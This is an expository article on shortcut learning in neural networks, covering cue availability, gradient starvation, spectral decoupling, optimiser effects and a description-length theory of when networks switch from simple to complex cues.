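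Low frequency isn't a good description of an accurate classifier as a whole, either. The same paper blended pairs of photographs step by step and tracked the output. In more accurate networks, the output varied more slowly between images of the same class and more quickly between images of different classes.

### Availability and predictive power

In most natural data, a cue that stands out may also predict well, which makes it hard to tell why a network relies on it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varied the two properties separately. Predictive power is the accuracy achievable with one cue alone, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input.

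Each of their examples starts with two numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut cue and $z_c$ for the core cue. The sign of $z_c$ matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of $z_s$ matches it equally often or less. The input is a list of 100 numbers:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

The vectors $w_s$ and $w_c$ have random directions and length one, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each cue appears. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut cue more available without changing how well it predicts. In further experiments, the researchers made a cue less available by first passing it through layers of a random network.

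Because the two cues were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have used both. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as the difference between the trained network's reliance on the shortcut cue and the ideal classifier's. When both cues were 90% accurate, networks relied too much on the more available one. If the gap in availability was large enough, they favoured the shortcut cue even when it was less accurate. The bias grew with the number of layers when the shortcut cue was 85% accurate and amplified 64 times as much as the other cue.

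Linear networks showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it. Early in training, a linear network also favours an amplified cue, because that cue produces a larger gradient. However, the best linear classifier offsets each cue's scale with a smaller or larger weight, so enough training should remove this preference.

A theoretical analysis in the same paper, based on the neural tangent kernel, gives the same contrast. A linear network is equally sensitive to the availability of both cues, whatever their scales. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) is biased towards the more available cue when this expression is positive:

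$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the amplifications, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ increase with predictive power. By this formula, the cue with the larger product of $a$ and $\mu$ wins, so a cue can make up for poor prediction by being more prominent. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$ and 85% to $\mu = 1.04$, so the 85% cue wins once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the 90% cue.

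That threshold is only a rough guide, because the result relies on an approximation of the ReLU kernel and on data with little spread within each class. The result shows which cue the network prefers, but it doesn't give a practical measure of how strong the preference is.

Hermann and colleagues also tested a more visual form of availability. They drew a circle and a square, each with a colour that predicted the label, and varied how much of the image each shape covered. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks rely on them.

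### What networks learn first

Networks often learn to output the average label for every example before they use the input at all. If 70% of the training images show cats, a network in this phase gives "cat" a score of about 0.7 for every picture. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved that this happens in deep linear networks with bias terms (adjustable constants added regardless of the input) trained on suitably symmetric data. They also saw this phase in convolutional networks, and signs of it in people who learned a similar task over three days.

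Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evidence that networks tend to learn simple statistics before finer ones. Networks first use differences between class averages, then how pairs of input values vary together, and later relations among three or more values. Language models' predictions first follow the frequencies of single words or word fragments, then of pairs, then of triples. A cue such as a green background changes the average colour of a class, so a network could exploit it early in training.

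Tsoy and Konstantinov, in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, worked out which cues a network with one hidden layer learns first. When the weights are very small, the output is close to zero for every example, so the units hardly affect one another. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the growth of each unit depends on a function that can be written, for ReLU units, as

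$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \max(0,\, v \cdot x_i)$$

where $v$ is the direction of the unit's input weights. $G$ measures how closely the unit's response to the training data agrees with the labels. Units that turn towards the directions where $|G|$ is largest grow exponentially faster than the rest and soon determine the output. Adding more units doesn't add more such directions, so a wide network begins by behaving like a small one.

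In the simplified data from Shah and colleagues' theorem, with equally common classes and the noise coordinates left out, $G$ is $1/4$ for a unit that responds only to the linear coordinate and $1/8$ for one that responds only to the slab. No mixture of the two gives a higher $G$ than the linear coordinate alone, so units aligned with the linear coordinate come to dominate.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also argue that the bias can get worse late in training. They trained a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of the digit-above-photograph images, in which the digit and photograph always matched. They periodically tested how well a linear classifier could recognise the photographs from the network's last-layer features. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone, and fell by about 8 points between epochs 64 and 256. With no penalty on large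 weights, the linear classifier kept its accuracy but needed much larger weights. The information about the photographs had probably weakened but not disappeared.

### One theory for several measures

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, treat a function as simple if the architecture can express it with few units. A unit is a hidden neuron in a fully connected network, a filter in a convolutional network, or an attention head in a transformer. For ReLU networks, simple functions are those with few kinks, which roughly means few linear pieces.

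The best solution for a small network reappears inside a larger one as a point where the gradient is zero. These points are usually saddles, from which the loss can still fall in some direction. Training slows down near a saddle, and the loss levels off. The network then leaves the saddle, behaving as if it had one more unit, and approaches the next one. As this repeats, the network learns increasingly complex functions.

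According to the theory, the weights in linear networks grow fastest along the directions in which inputs and labels are most strongly correlated. Amplifying a cue makes it more available and strengthens that correlation, so the network learns it earlier. In some other networks, including simplified attention models, the differences in learning speed come from the random starting weights, because units that start out larger learn faster.

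Zhang and colleagues analyse training in detail only for certain two-layer networks, and their analysis is partly heuristic. The same architecture can also learn smoothly rather than in stages if it starts from different weights.

Spectral bias is harder to fit into this account because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, it concerns the frequencies of the learned function, whereas the order in which networks learn simple and finer statistics concerns the data. They suggest that networks may be biased towards patterns that occur often in training data, and that these patterns are simple by both measures because of nature or the way people collect data.

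The measures rank some cues differently. "Is the number of ones even?" is a very short rule, but changing any single input reverses the answer, so the function varies as fast as possible. It is also slow to learn. According to earlier work cited in *Sometimes less is more* (2026), standard networks need roughly $n^{O(k)}$ steps to learn this rule for $k$ bits hidden among $n$.

The number of linear pieces and the frequency can also rank cues differently. A 3-slab cue needs two cuts however narrow its middle region is, but a narrower region requires the output to change faster. In Hermann and colleagues' basic experiments, each cue needed a single cut, so counting pieces would not predict a preference.

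### Is the account circular?

The claim that networks rely on simple cues predicts nothing if "simple" only means "whatever networks rely on". Some of the reasoning in this field comes close to this circularity. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds and found that the background influenced predictions more than its predictive power could justify. They concluded that the background must be more available, which on its own infers availability from the preference it is supposed to explain. But they then made the background less available by enlarging the birds, removing patches of background or taking out its colour. Networks got better at classifying birds on misleading backgrounds, as the account predicts.

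Scimeca and colleagues measured the complexity of their four cues by training networks on each cue separately and finding the smallest ResNet that could fit the labels with less than 1% error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 weren't enough. The ResNet had relied on the cues in the same order, most on colour and least on orientation.

The measurement depends on training, but it isn't circular, because it is taken on each cue alone and then used to predict what happens when the cues compete. That prediction could have failed. But there are only 24 ways to rank four cues, so a single match is modest evidence. For the faces, calling ethnicity the simplest cue would be circular unless someone measured its complexity separately.

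Other measures need no training. Anyone with the training data can calculate $G$, and the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel follow from the architecture and the inputs. For images, Hermann and Lampinen's decoding test from the previous section works on untrained networks.

These measures all depend on the network as well as the cue. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* shows, for example, that two-layer networks without bias terms can't represent certain low-frequency functions. *Sometimes less is more* cites networks with specially designed activation functions that favour complex functions over simple ones. The arrangement of the data matters too. Rahaman and colleagues found that fast-varying functions become easier to learn when the inputs lie on a curve that winds through the input space. If a label alternates along such a curve,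 a few cuts through the input space may be enough to separate its values.

In ordinary photographs, the cues themselves are hard to identify. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that defining a shortcut requires comparing features, so someone has to name the candidates and find images in which they vary separately. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes a similar problem with earlier measures, which need carefully controlled datasets, and proposes a measure based on frequency. Such a measure can describe a network's function as a whole, but two networks that rely on different cues may get the same score.

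## Why does learning stop once a simple cue works?

Learning slows once a simple cue works because each training example produces a weaker training signal as the network gets better at classifying it. All the cues in an example share that signal, so learning one cue early can leave too little signal to learn the others. Researchers call this gradient starvation. It explains fairly well why networks ignore redundant cues, but not why they ignore complex cues that would correct their remaining errors.

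### How the training signal fades

Suppose the labels are $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the network classifies an input by the sign of its output $f(x)$. The margin of an example is $m = y f(x)$, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The cross-entropy loss is then $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its slope gives the strength with which the example pulls on the weights:

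$$p(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The pull is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5.

Suppose a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, has two cues that both predict the label $y$ perfectly, $x_1 = 4y$ and $x_2 = y$. Both weights start at zero. At each step, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its cue, so $w_1$ always grows four times as fast as $w_2$. The margin is therefore $4w_1 + w_2 = 17w_2$. When the margin reaches 5, $w_1$ is 1.18 and $w_2$ is 0.29, so $x_1$ contributes 4.71 of the margin and $x_2$ only 0.29.

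A model trained on $x_2$ alone would reach a margin of 5, but only after 17 times as much training as the two-cue model. This slowness only partly explains why the two-cue model relies so little on $x_2$. With the same amount of training as the two-cue model, the $x_2$ model would reach a margin of 2.07, seven times what $x_2$ supplies when $x_1$ is present. If $x_1$ reverses at test time, the two-cue model's margin becomes about −4.4 and its prediction is wrong, while the $x_2$ model would still be right.

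More training doesn't help. For $x_2$ to supply a margin of 5 in the two-cue model, the total margin would have to reach 85, with $x_1$ supplying the other 80. Reaching a total of 85 would take about $5 \times 10^{34}$ times as long as reaching 5.

The two cues in this example are equally complex, but $x_1$ is larger, and so more available in the previous section's sense. Starvation can reinforce a head start whatever its cause.

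Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term for cues that differ in how often they occur. In their setting, every example of one class contains a cue $x_1$, a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contains $x_2$, and neither cue occurs in the other class. The weight for $x_2$ gets a signal only from examples that also contain $x_1$, and $x_1$ is already shrinking their pull. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that if training stops once the network assigns every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$, its probability for an input that contains only $x_2$ is at most

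$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}$$

If the network must reach 99.99% and $x_2$ occurs in a tenth of the examples, the bound is 72%. If $x_2$ occurs in a hundredth, the bound falls to 52%, barely better than guessing, even though $x_2$ identifies the class with certainty. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer. It relies on strong assumptions about the starting weights and treats the examples of a class as identical except for $x_2$.

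Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs and trained a network to tell them apart. It classified all the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the originals. The brightness cue was easy to extract as well as present in every picture, so we can't conclude from this experiment that the network relied on it because it was frequent.

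### A theory of starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, show that starvation can change the shape of the decision boundary. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the crescents slightly, opening a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network learned a boundary that used only the horizontal coordinate and ran very close to the points. Training longer or using weight decay, dropout or Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

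Their theory describes very wide networks, whose output is close to a linear function of the parameters throughout training:

$$\hat{y} = \Phi_0\theta$$

Here $\hat{y}$ lists the outputs for all training examples, and $\theta$ is how far the parameters have moved from their starting values. Each row of $\Phi_0$ gives the sensitivity of one example's output to each parameter at the start of training. With the labels on the diagonal of a matrix $Y$, a singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent directions:

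$$Y\Phi_0 = USV^\top$$

Pezeshki and colleagues define the features as the columns of $V$, which are directions in parameter space. The singular value $s_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $U_{ij}$ is the weight of that feature in example $i$. The network's response to the features is $z = U^\top Y\hat{y}$, so $z_j$ adds up the margins of all the examples, weighted by how much of feature $j$ each contains. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if the response to $j$ at the end of training, $z_j^*$, falls as $i$ gets stronger:

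$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Theorem 2 proves this for two slightly overlapping features with $s_1 > s_2$. Each feature appears mainly in its own example or block of examples, but also has a small weight, of size $\delta$, in the other's. Strengthening feature 1 therefore also raises the margin of the examples that mainly carry feature 2. Those examples then contribute less to the gradient, which leaves less signal for learning feature 2.

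The theorem assumes the wide-network linear regime, two classes and two coupled features. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to more features, taken in pairs, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

These features also differ from cues. The two cues in the worked example always agree, so they form a single direction, proportional to $(4, 1)$. The theory treats them as one feature, so it can't describe one cue starving the other of gradient.

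### Spectral decoupling

The theory suggests a remedy. With weight decay, the loss includes a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ (here $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty). Setting the gradient to zero gives $\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Phi_0^\top Y p$, where $p$ lists the pulls of the examples. The margins are then

$$m = Y\Phi_0\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,US^2U^\top p$$

The matrix $US^2U^\top$ mixes the examples, so each example's margin depends on the pulls of the others and on the strengths of the features they share.

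Pezeshki and colleagues replace the penalty on the weights with one on the outputs, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat{y}\|^2$. They call this spectral decoupling. The square of an output equals the square of its margin, so the loss splits into a separate term for each example:

$$\sum_i \Big[\log(1+e^{-m_i}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}m_i^2\Big]$$

If the network is flexible enough to produce any set of outputs, every term reaches its minimum where $p(m_i) = \lambda m_i$. Neither $U$ nor $S$ appears in this condition, so the strength of one feature no longer affects the margins, which are all equal. With $\lambda = 0.01$, for instance, training ends with a margin of about 3.4 on every example.

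But the penalty would not change the split between the cues in the worked example. Every training step still moves the weights along $(4, 1)$, so $x_1$ contributes sixteen times as much to the margin as $x_2$, however large the margin is when training ends. A penalty on outputs can favour one cue over another only if some training examples combine the cues differently. This may be why spectral decoupling failed on a later test with image collages, where all the cues agree throughout training.

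It helped considerably on other tests. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested it again on three standard datasets. In CelebA, the task is to classify celebrities' hair colour from photographs, and hair colour correlates with gender. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the toxic label correlates with mentions of demographic groups.

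| Test | Standard training | Spectral decoupling | Experiment by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially altered images | 30.1% | 67.7% | Pezeshki and colleagues |
| Colored MNIST, colours mostly reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% | Pezeshki and colleagues |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% | Pezeshki and colleagues |
| CelebA, worst group | 72.8% | 81.4% | Puli and colleagues |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 70.8% | 80.5% | Puli and colleagues |
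| CivilComments, worst group | 60.1% | 69.9% | Puli and colleagues |

The two CelebA results differ mostly in the baseline. Puli and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to tune the learning rate and weight decay of standard training, and found that these settings alone could change the result by more than 20 percentage points. Against that stronger baseline, spectral decoupling gained about 9 points, instead of the 43 reported by Pezeshki and colleagues. When Puli and colleagues tuned without group labels, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 57.5% to 70.3%. They averaged each figure over only two runs. The version Pezeshki and colleagues used on CelebA had four settings to tune and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

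Colored MNIST is a weaker test of starvation than it looks, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In training, colour matches the label 80% of the time in one part of the data and 90% in the other. The experimenters also flipped a quarter of the labels, so a network that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. A network that follows colour therefore isn't overlooking a better cue.

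The network trained with spectral decoupling had also learned colour. When the images contained only colour, and it pointed to the wrong label, the network scored 9.4%, the same as the standard network. But it was much less confident in these answers, so when the images also contained digits, shape could outweigh colour. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the method's settings using data from the test environment, and they present the result only as a sign that spectral decoupling can influence which cues a network learns.

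### Why don't the exceptions restore the signal?

Starvation depends on the simple cue raising the margin of nearly every example. The cue doesn't do this for exceptions, the training examples in which it points to the wrong label. If the trained model in the worked example received an example with $x_1$ reversed, that example's pull would be 0.99, about 150 times that of an ordinary example.

So exceptions should provide plenty of signal for learning the complex cue. Yet in the slab experiments, the networks memorised most of the exceptions instead. Starvation alone doesn't explain this, but a margin-based account by Puli and colleagues may.

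It builds on a 2018 result by Soudry and colleagues. If a linear model can classify all the training data correctly, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually turns its weights towards the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1. In the worked example, $x_2$ alone would need a weight of 1 to reach that margin, while $x_1$ alone would need 0.25. The combination with the smallest sum of squares is $4/17$ on $x_1$ and $1/17$ on $x_2$, the same 4:1 ratio as before.

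Puli and colleagues then add exceptions. Each of their inputs has 300 coordinates:

$$x = [Bz,\; y,\; \text{noise}]$$

The cue $z$ matches the label 90% of the time, and $B = 10$ makes it ten times as large as the second coordinate, which is always correct. The other 298 coordinates are random noise. A linear model could score 100% by using the second coordinate alone. The one trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy, but on test data in which $z$ matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

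The model had instead combined the shortcut with memorised noise. The shortcut is so large that it needs only a small weight to classify 90% of the examples. The model can fix the exceptions by adding weights that match the noise in each one. This raises their margins in proportion to $d$, the number of coordinates, but disturbs the other examples only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. With enough noise coordinates, memorising the exceptions takes smaller weights than relying on the correct cue. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution then depends more on the shortcut than on the correct cue, provided exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data and $B$ is large enough.

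They also proved that if there are more examples than coordinates, any linear classifier with the same margin on every example must rely on the correct cue alone. The shortcut would raise some margins and lower others, and there aren't enough noise coordinates to even them out. They proposed several losses that favour equal margins, and counted spectral decoupling among them. All of these beat standard training on the three datasets in the table.

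Puli and colleagues present this as a better explanation of spectral decoupling than the original one, because the method works on this data even though Pezeshki and colleagues' assumptions don't hold for it. The objection is fair, but the two accounts are compatible, because spectral decoupling removes the coupling between examples and equalises their margins in the same step, as the derivation above shows. For standard training, starvation describes how the signal fades during a run, including one that stops early, while the max-margin result describes where a very long run ends up.

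The theorem on equal margins doesn't cover most modern networks, which have more parameters than training examples. Such a network can reach equal margins in many ways, including by using a shortcut and memorising the exceptions.

A preference for large margins is compatible with the earlier finding that simplicity bias leaves inputs close to the decision boundary, because the two involve different quantities. The max-margin result compares the model's output with the size of its weights. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a network can have a large margin in the space of its hidden units even when a small change to the input is enough to flip its answer.

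### Does random noise in training help?

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* argues that the randomness of small training batches favours the core cue, which is always correct. The paper assumes the network already contains two separate subnetworks, one for the core cue and one for the shortcut. It treats each training example as a player in a game with two strategies, strengthening one subnetwork or the other. The payoff is how much the example's loss falls after an update. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads to more examples, and a few examples switch at random.

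The theory predicts that, in the long run, nearly all examples strengthen the shortcut subnetwork if every step uses the full dataset, but nearly all strengthen the core subnetwork if steps use small batches. By chance, some small batches contain a high share of examples that strengthen the core subnetwork, so this behavior can spread even while it is rare in the dataset as a whole.

The paper tests this on Colored MNIST. Colour accounts for 25.4% of the variation between images and the digit class for 16.6%, which may be why the network learned colour first. After full-batch training, the examples' gradients still clustered by colour, but after training with batches of 128, they clustered by digit class. Accuracy on ordinary test data was 97.1% with full batches and 98.1% with small ones, but this is weak evidence about whether the network relied on colour, because colour has the same relation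 to the label in that data as in training.

The prediction for small batches does not hold in general. Vasudeva and colleagues trained with small batches, and their networks still mostly followed the digit in the digit-above-photograph images. The game-theory paper suggests two reasons why networks may favour the shortcut in practice. The first is that memorising noise lowers the loss on the remaining examples, which reduces the core strategy's advantage. The second is that a network that has strengthened the shortcut for long enough is hard to shift to the core cue. The theory also uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, so it does not capture how the pull fades in the worked example.

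### Do optimisers differ?

Optimisers differ in how strongly they favour simple cues, but none is better in every case. Without its running averages, Adam moves every weight by the same amount at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. In the worked example, both weights would then be 1 when the margin reaches 5, with $x_1$ supplying 4 and $x_2$ supplying 1. This 4 to 1 ratio is smaller than the 16 to 1 under gradient descent, but reversing $x_1$ would still make the prediction wrong.

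The experiments by Vasudeva and colleagues, including the comparison on digit-above-photograph images described earlier, are consistent with this weaker bias. They also built a task with 50 binary inputs, in which a complicated rule on eight of the inputs determined the label and another input was strongly correlated with the label. SGD reached 89.6% test accuracy and Adam 97.9%, and the complicated rule was easier to decode from the network trained with Adam. Adam also had better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and a dataset of sentence pairs.

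Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, goes further. It splits the gradient of each weight matrix into singular directions and gives them all the same size, so weak directions grow as fast as strong ones. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified Muon on two-layer linear networks. Gradient descent learns the directions one at a time, starting with the strongest. The simplified Muon learns them all at once and finishes the weakest first. (It would not help in the worked example, where the two cues form a single direction.)

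To see whether this protects against shortcuts, they added one pixel to images of handwritten digits, whose position identified the digit, and tested the networks on digits without the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was dim, and Muon did better when it was bright. Learning the strongest cue first helps when the pixel is dim, because the digit is then the stronger cue, but it leads to the shortcut when the pixel is bright. The comparison uses each network's best accuracy during training, which a developer could find only by testing on images without the pixel.

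Learning in order can also help a model generalize. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested them on steps of −2, which were not in the training data. The transformer trained with SGD handled these nearly as well as steps of 2. The one trained with Muon did poorly, apparently because it had learned the step sizes more separately, without the common rule. These are toy tasks, and the paper doesn't establish whether the same happens in large models.

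Muon's behaviour also depends on the batch size. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that noise from small batches can restore the order in which gradient descent learns. In their simplified model, Muon keeps only the sign of the gradient along each direction. If $a$ is the true gradient along a direction and $\xi$ is random noise with standard deviation $s$, much larger than $a$, then the average step is

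$$\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(a+\xi)] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{a}{s}$$

A direction with twice the gradient then moves twice as fast on average, as it would under gradient descent, so the network learns strong directions before weak ones.

Jacobs and Burkholz also found some evidence for this in larger networks. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches lowered the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions a network makes substantial use of. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised total effective rank by only 0.6%. Effective rank also doesn't show which cues a network uses. Dragutinović and colleagues used random batches in their pixel experiment and still found a difference between Muon and SGD, so batch noise doesn't always remove that difference.

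Noise from small batches moves training away from the shortcut in the game-theory model, but restores a preference for strong cues in Muon. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two analyses make different assumptions about what the noise does, and a strong cue isn't always a shortcut. But there is no basis yet for a general rule about whether small batches reduce or increase reliance on simple cues.

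### What the theory leaves out

Most of this theory describes how a model weighs cues it can already extract. In the wide-network regime, the features are fixed before training starts. The game-theory paper points out this limitation but then assumes that the subnetworks for both cues already exist. A real network has to build a detector for a complex cue, such as the outline of a truck, across several layers.

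Adding even one layer makes starvation worse. Suppose each weight in the worked example is the product of two trainable numbers, as in a simple two-layer network, and both weights start at 0.01. Each weight then grows at a rate proportional to the product of its current size, the pull and the size of the cue. When the margin reaches 5, $x_1$ supplies 4.97 and $x_2$ only 0.03, a tenth of its share in the one-layer model. The weight on the larger cue grows exponentially faster, so the pull has nearly vanished before the weight on the smaller cue has grown much.

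A nonlinear cue has another disadvantage, because its parts, like the two sides of a slab, may be useless until the network combines them. None of the theories above predicts how long a deep network needs to combine them, or how much signal must remain for it to succeed.

In the decoding experiments described earlier, Kirichenko and colleagues could reliably decode the car and truck photographs only when the training data included some exceptions. Starvation would predict this, since exceptions keep changing the weights after the other examples have nearly stopped doing so. Vasudeva and colleagues' training data also included exceptions, and their networks learned much about the photographs but still followed the digit. A few exceptions may therefore be enough for a network to learn a complex cue, but not enough to make it base its answers on that cue.

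## How much data moves a network off a simple cue, and does the move always help?

The number of exceptions needed to move a network off a simple cue depends on how much harder the complex cue is to learn and how much better it predicts. With one set of coloured digits, one exception in a hundred was enough to move a network most of the way from colour to shape. With the digit-above-photograph images, networks still followed the digit when one image in twenty was an exception. The move doesn't always make a network more robust, because complex cues can also be unreliable.

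### Counting exceptions in coloured digits

Several datasets of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label are called Colored MNIST. The one in the previous section had two classes and many deliberately wrong labels. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a cleaner version with ten classes, called Biased MNIST. Each digit has its own background colour. A training image gets its digit's colour with probability $\rho$ and one of the other nine colours otherwise, so the share of exceptions is $1-\rho$.

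They trained a convolutional network with four layers in the standard way and tested it on digits with random background colours. A network that used only colour would score about 10% on these images, the same as guessing. The accuracies are averages of three runs:

| Share of exceptions | Approximate number in 60,000 training images | Accuracy with random colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 60 | 10.4% |
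| 0.3% | 180 | 33.4% |
| 0.5% | 300 | 72.1% |
| 1% | 600 | 89.1% |

Sixty exceptions, or about six per digit, had almost no effect. Most of the improvement came as the share of exceptions rose from 0.1% to 0.5%. Even at 1%, the network probably still relied partly on colour, since convolutional networks routinely get about 99% of ordinary MNIST digits right.

On test images coloured like the training images, all four networks scored 100%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed any difference between them. (Bahng and colleagues describe these images as having the same share of exceptions as the training data. But a network that could see only colour also scored 100% on them, when 1% of exceptions should have limited it to about 99%. The images probably contained no exceptions.)

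*RC2020 Report* (2021), an attempt to reproduce the paper, replicated its results on the coloured digits but not on ImageNet photographs. In the digit results, some debiasing methods reached higher accuracy with the same number of exceptions.

The number and share of exceptions rise together in this experiment, so it can't show which one matters. But more images of the same kind don't help if none are exceptions, as *REPAIR* (2019) points out for another coloured version of MNIST.

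### The cost of a rule in bits

Marty and colleagues offer a way to calculate how much data a network should need to switch away from a simple cue. They treat learning as a compression problem. Suppose two people have the same images, but only one has the labels and wants to send those labels to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender can state a rule for predicting the labels, then send whatever information the rule leaves out. A simple rule takes few bits to state, but if it predicts badly, the sender needs more bits for the labels.

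For a rule $p$ and $N$ training examples, the expected description length is

$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

plus a term that is the same for every rule. $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to state the rule. $D(p)$ is the average number of excess bits per label, compared with the best possible predictor. The theory predicts that a network will use the rule with the lowest total cost.

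For example, suppose a simple rule costs 100 bits to state and 0.3 excess bits per label, while a complex rule costs 1,000 bits and 0.05 per label. With 1,000 examples, the simple rule is cheaper, at 400 bits against 1,050. With 10,000 examples, it costs 3,100 bits and the complex rule only 1,500. The costs are equal at

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}} = \frac{1000-100}{0.3-0.05} = 3600$$

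The complex rule is the better choice beyond that point. The switch to it comes later when the rules differ more in complexity and earlier when they differ more in predictive power. If the simple rule predicts perfectly, the complex rule has no predictive advantage to offset its complexity, so the switch never comes. This agrees with the slab experiments in which every cue was perfect.

The formula also gives a rough idea of what exceptions do in the coloured digits. If shape determines the label and a share $\varepsilon$ of the images are exceptions, a rule based on colour alone has an excess cost per label of

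$$D = (1-\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon} + \varepsilon\log_2\frac{9}{\varepsilon}$$

This is about 0.015 bits per image when 0.1% of the images are exceptions and 0.11 bits when 1% are. Over 60,000 images, the totals are about 870 and 6,700 bits. The theory would therefore account for the results if learning shape takes a few thousand more bits than learning colour. Bahng and colleagues didn't measure how many bits either takes, so this is only a consistency check.

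The slab networks that ignored a better cue may fit the theory too. The noisy linear cue left 10% of the labels to chance. Specifying those labels takes an average of 0.1 bits per training example, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. If stating the 7-slab rule takes more bits than that, ignoring it was correct by this standard. The theory also implies that the networks would have switched to the 7-slab rule with enough additional data.

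### Testing the prediction

Nobody can read the cost of stating a rule directly off a network's weights. Marty and colleagues estimate it from how much data a network needs to learn the rule. They scramble all the cues but one, train networks on larger and larger parts of the data, and check how well each network predicts the examples that come next. The estimate is

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i) - \log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i)\Big]$$

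where $p_i$ is the network trained on the examples before $i$ and $p_N$ is the final network. Each term is the number of extra bits the label costs because the network hasn't finished learning. A simple cue, by this measure, is one that a network learns from few examples. Like Scimeca and colleagues' measure of complexity, it is taken on each cue alone, which avoids circularity.

They trained small fully connected networks to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using training sets of many sizes. At each size, they scrambled one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy fell. The observed switching point was the size at which scrambling the second cue began to reduce accuracy more than scrambling the first.

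In one scenario, the digit's shape always gave the right label, while its colour, red or green, matched the label only 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when the training set was small and switched to shape at about the predicted size. In this scenario, more data made them more robust.

The other scenario had the opposite outcome. The experimenters flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could give at most 85% accuracy. Colour alone was useless, because green meant "0 to 4" in half of the images and "5 to 9" in the other half. But each image had a pattern in its last column of pixels that revealed which meaning applied. A network could get every label right by combining colour with this pattern, but to do so it had to memorise 100 random patterns, 50 for each meaning.

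The networks relied mainly on shape when trained on medium-sized datasets, but switched to the patterns when larger datasets made these worth memorising. After the switch, a network would do badly on images with new patterns, even if the digits looked the same. The same might happen to a medical model with enough data to learn the quirks of many individual scanners and the disease rate at each hospital. A smaller dataset would prevent this, because learning so many scanners would not be worthwhile.

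Marty and colleagues repeated the experiment with different settings. Networks stopped using colour sooner when it was less reliable, and took longer to switch to the patterns when there were more of them to memorise. The predicted switching points were close to the observed ones, and the correlation between them was 0.976.

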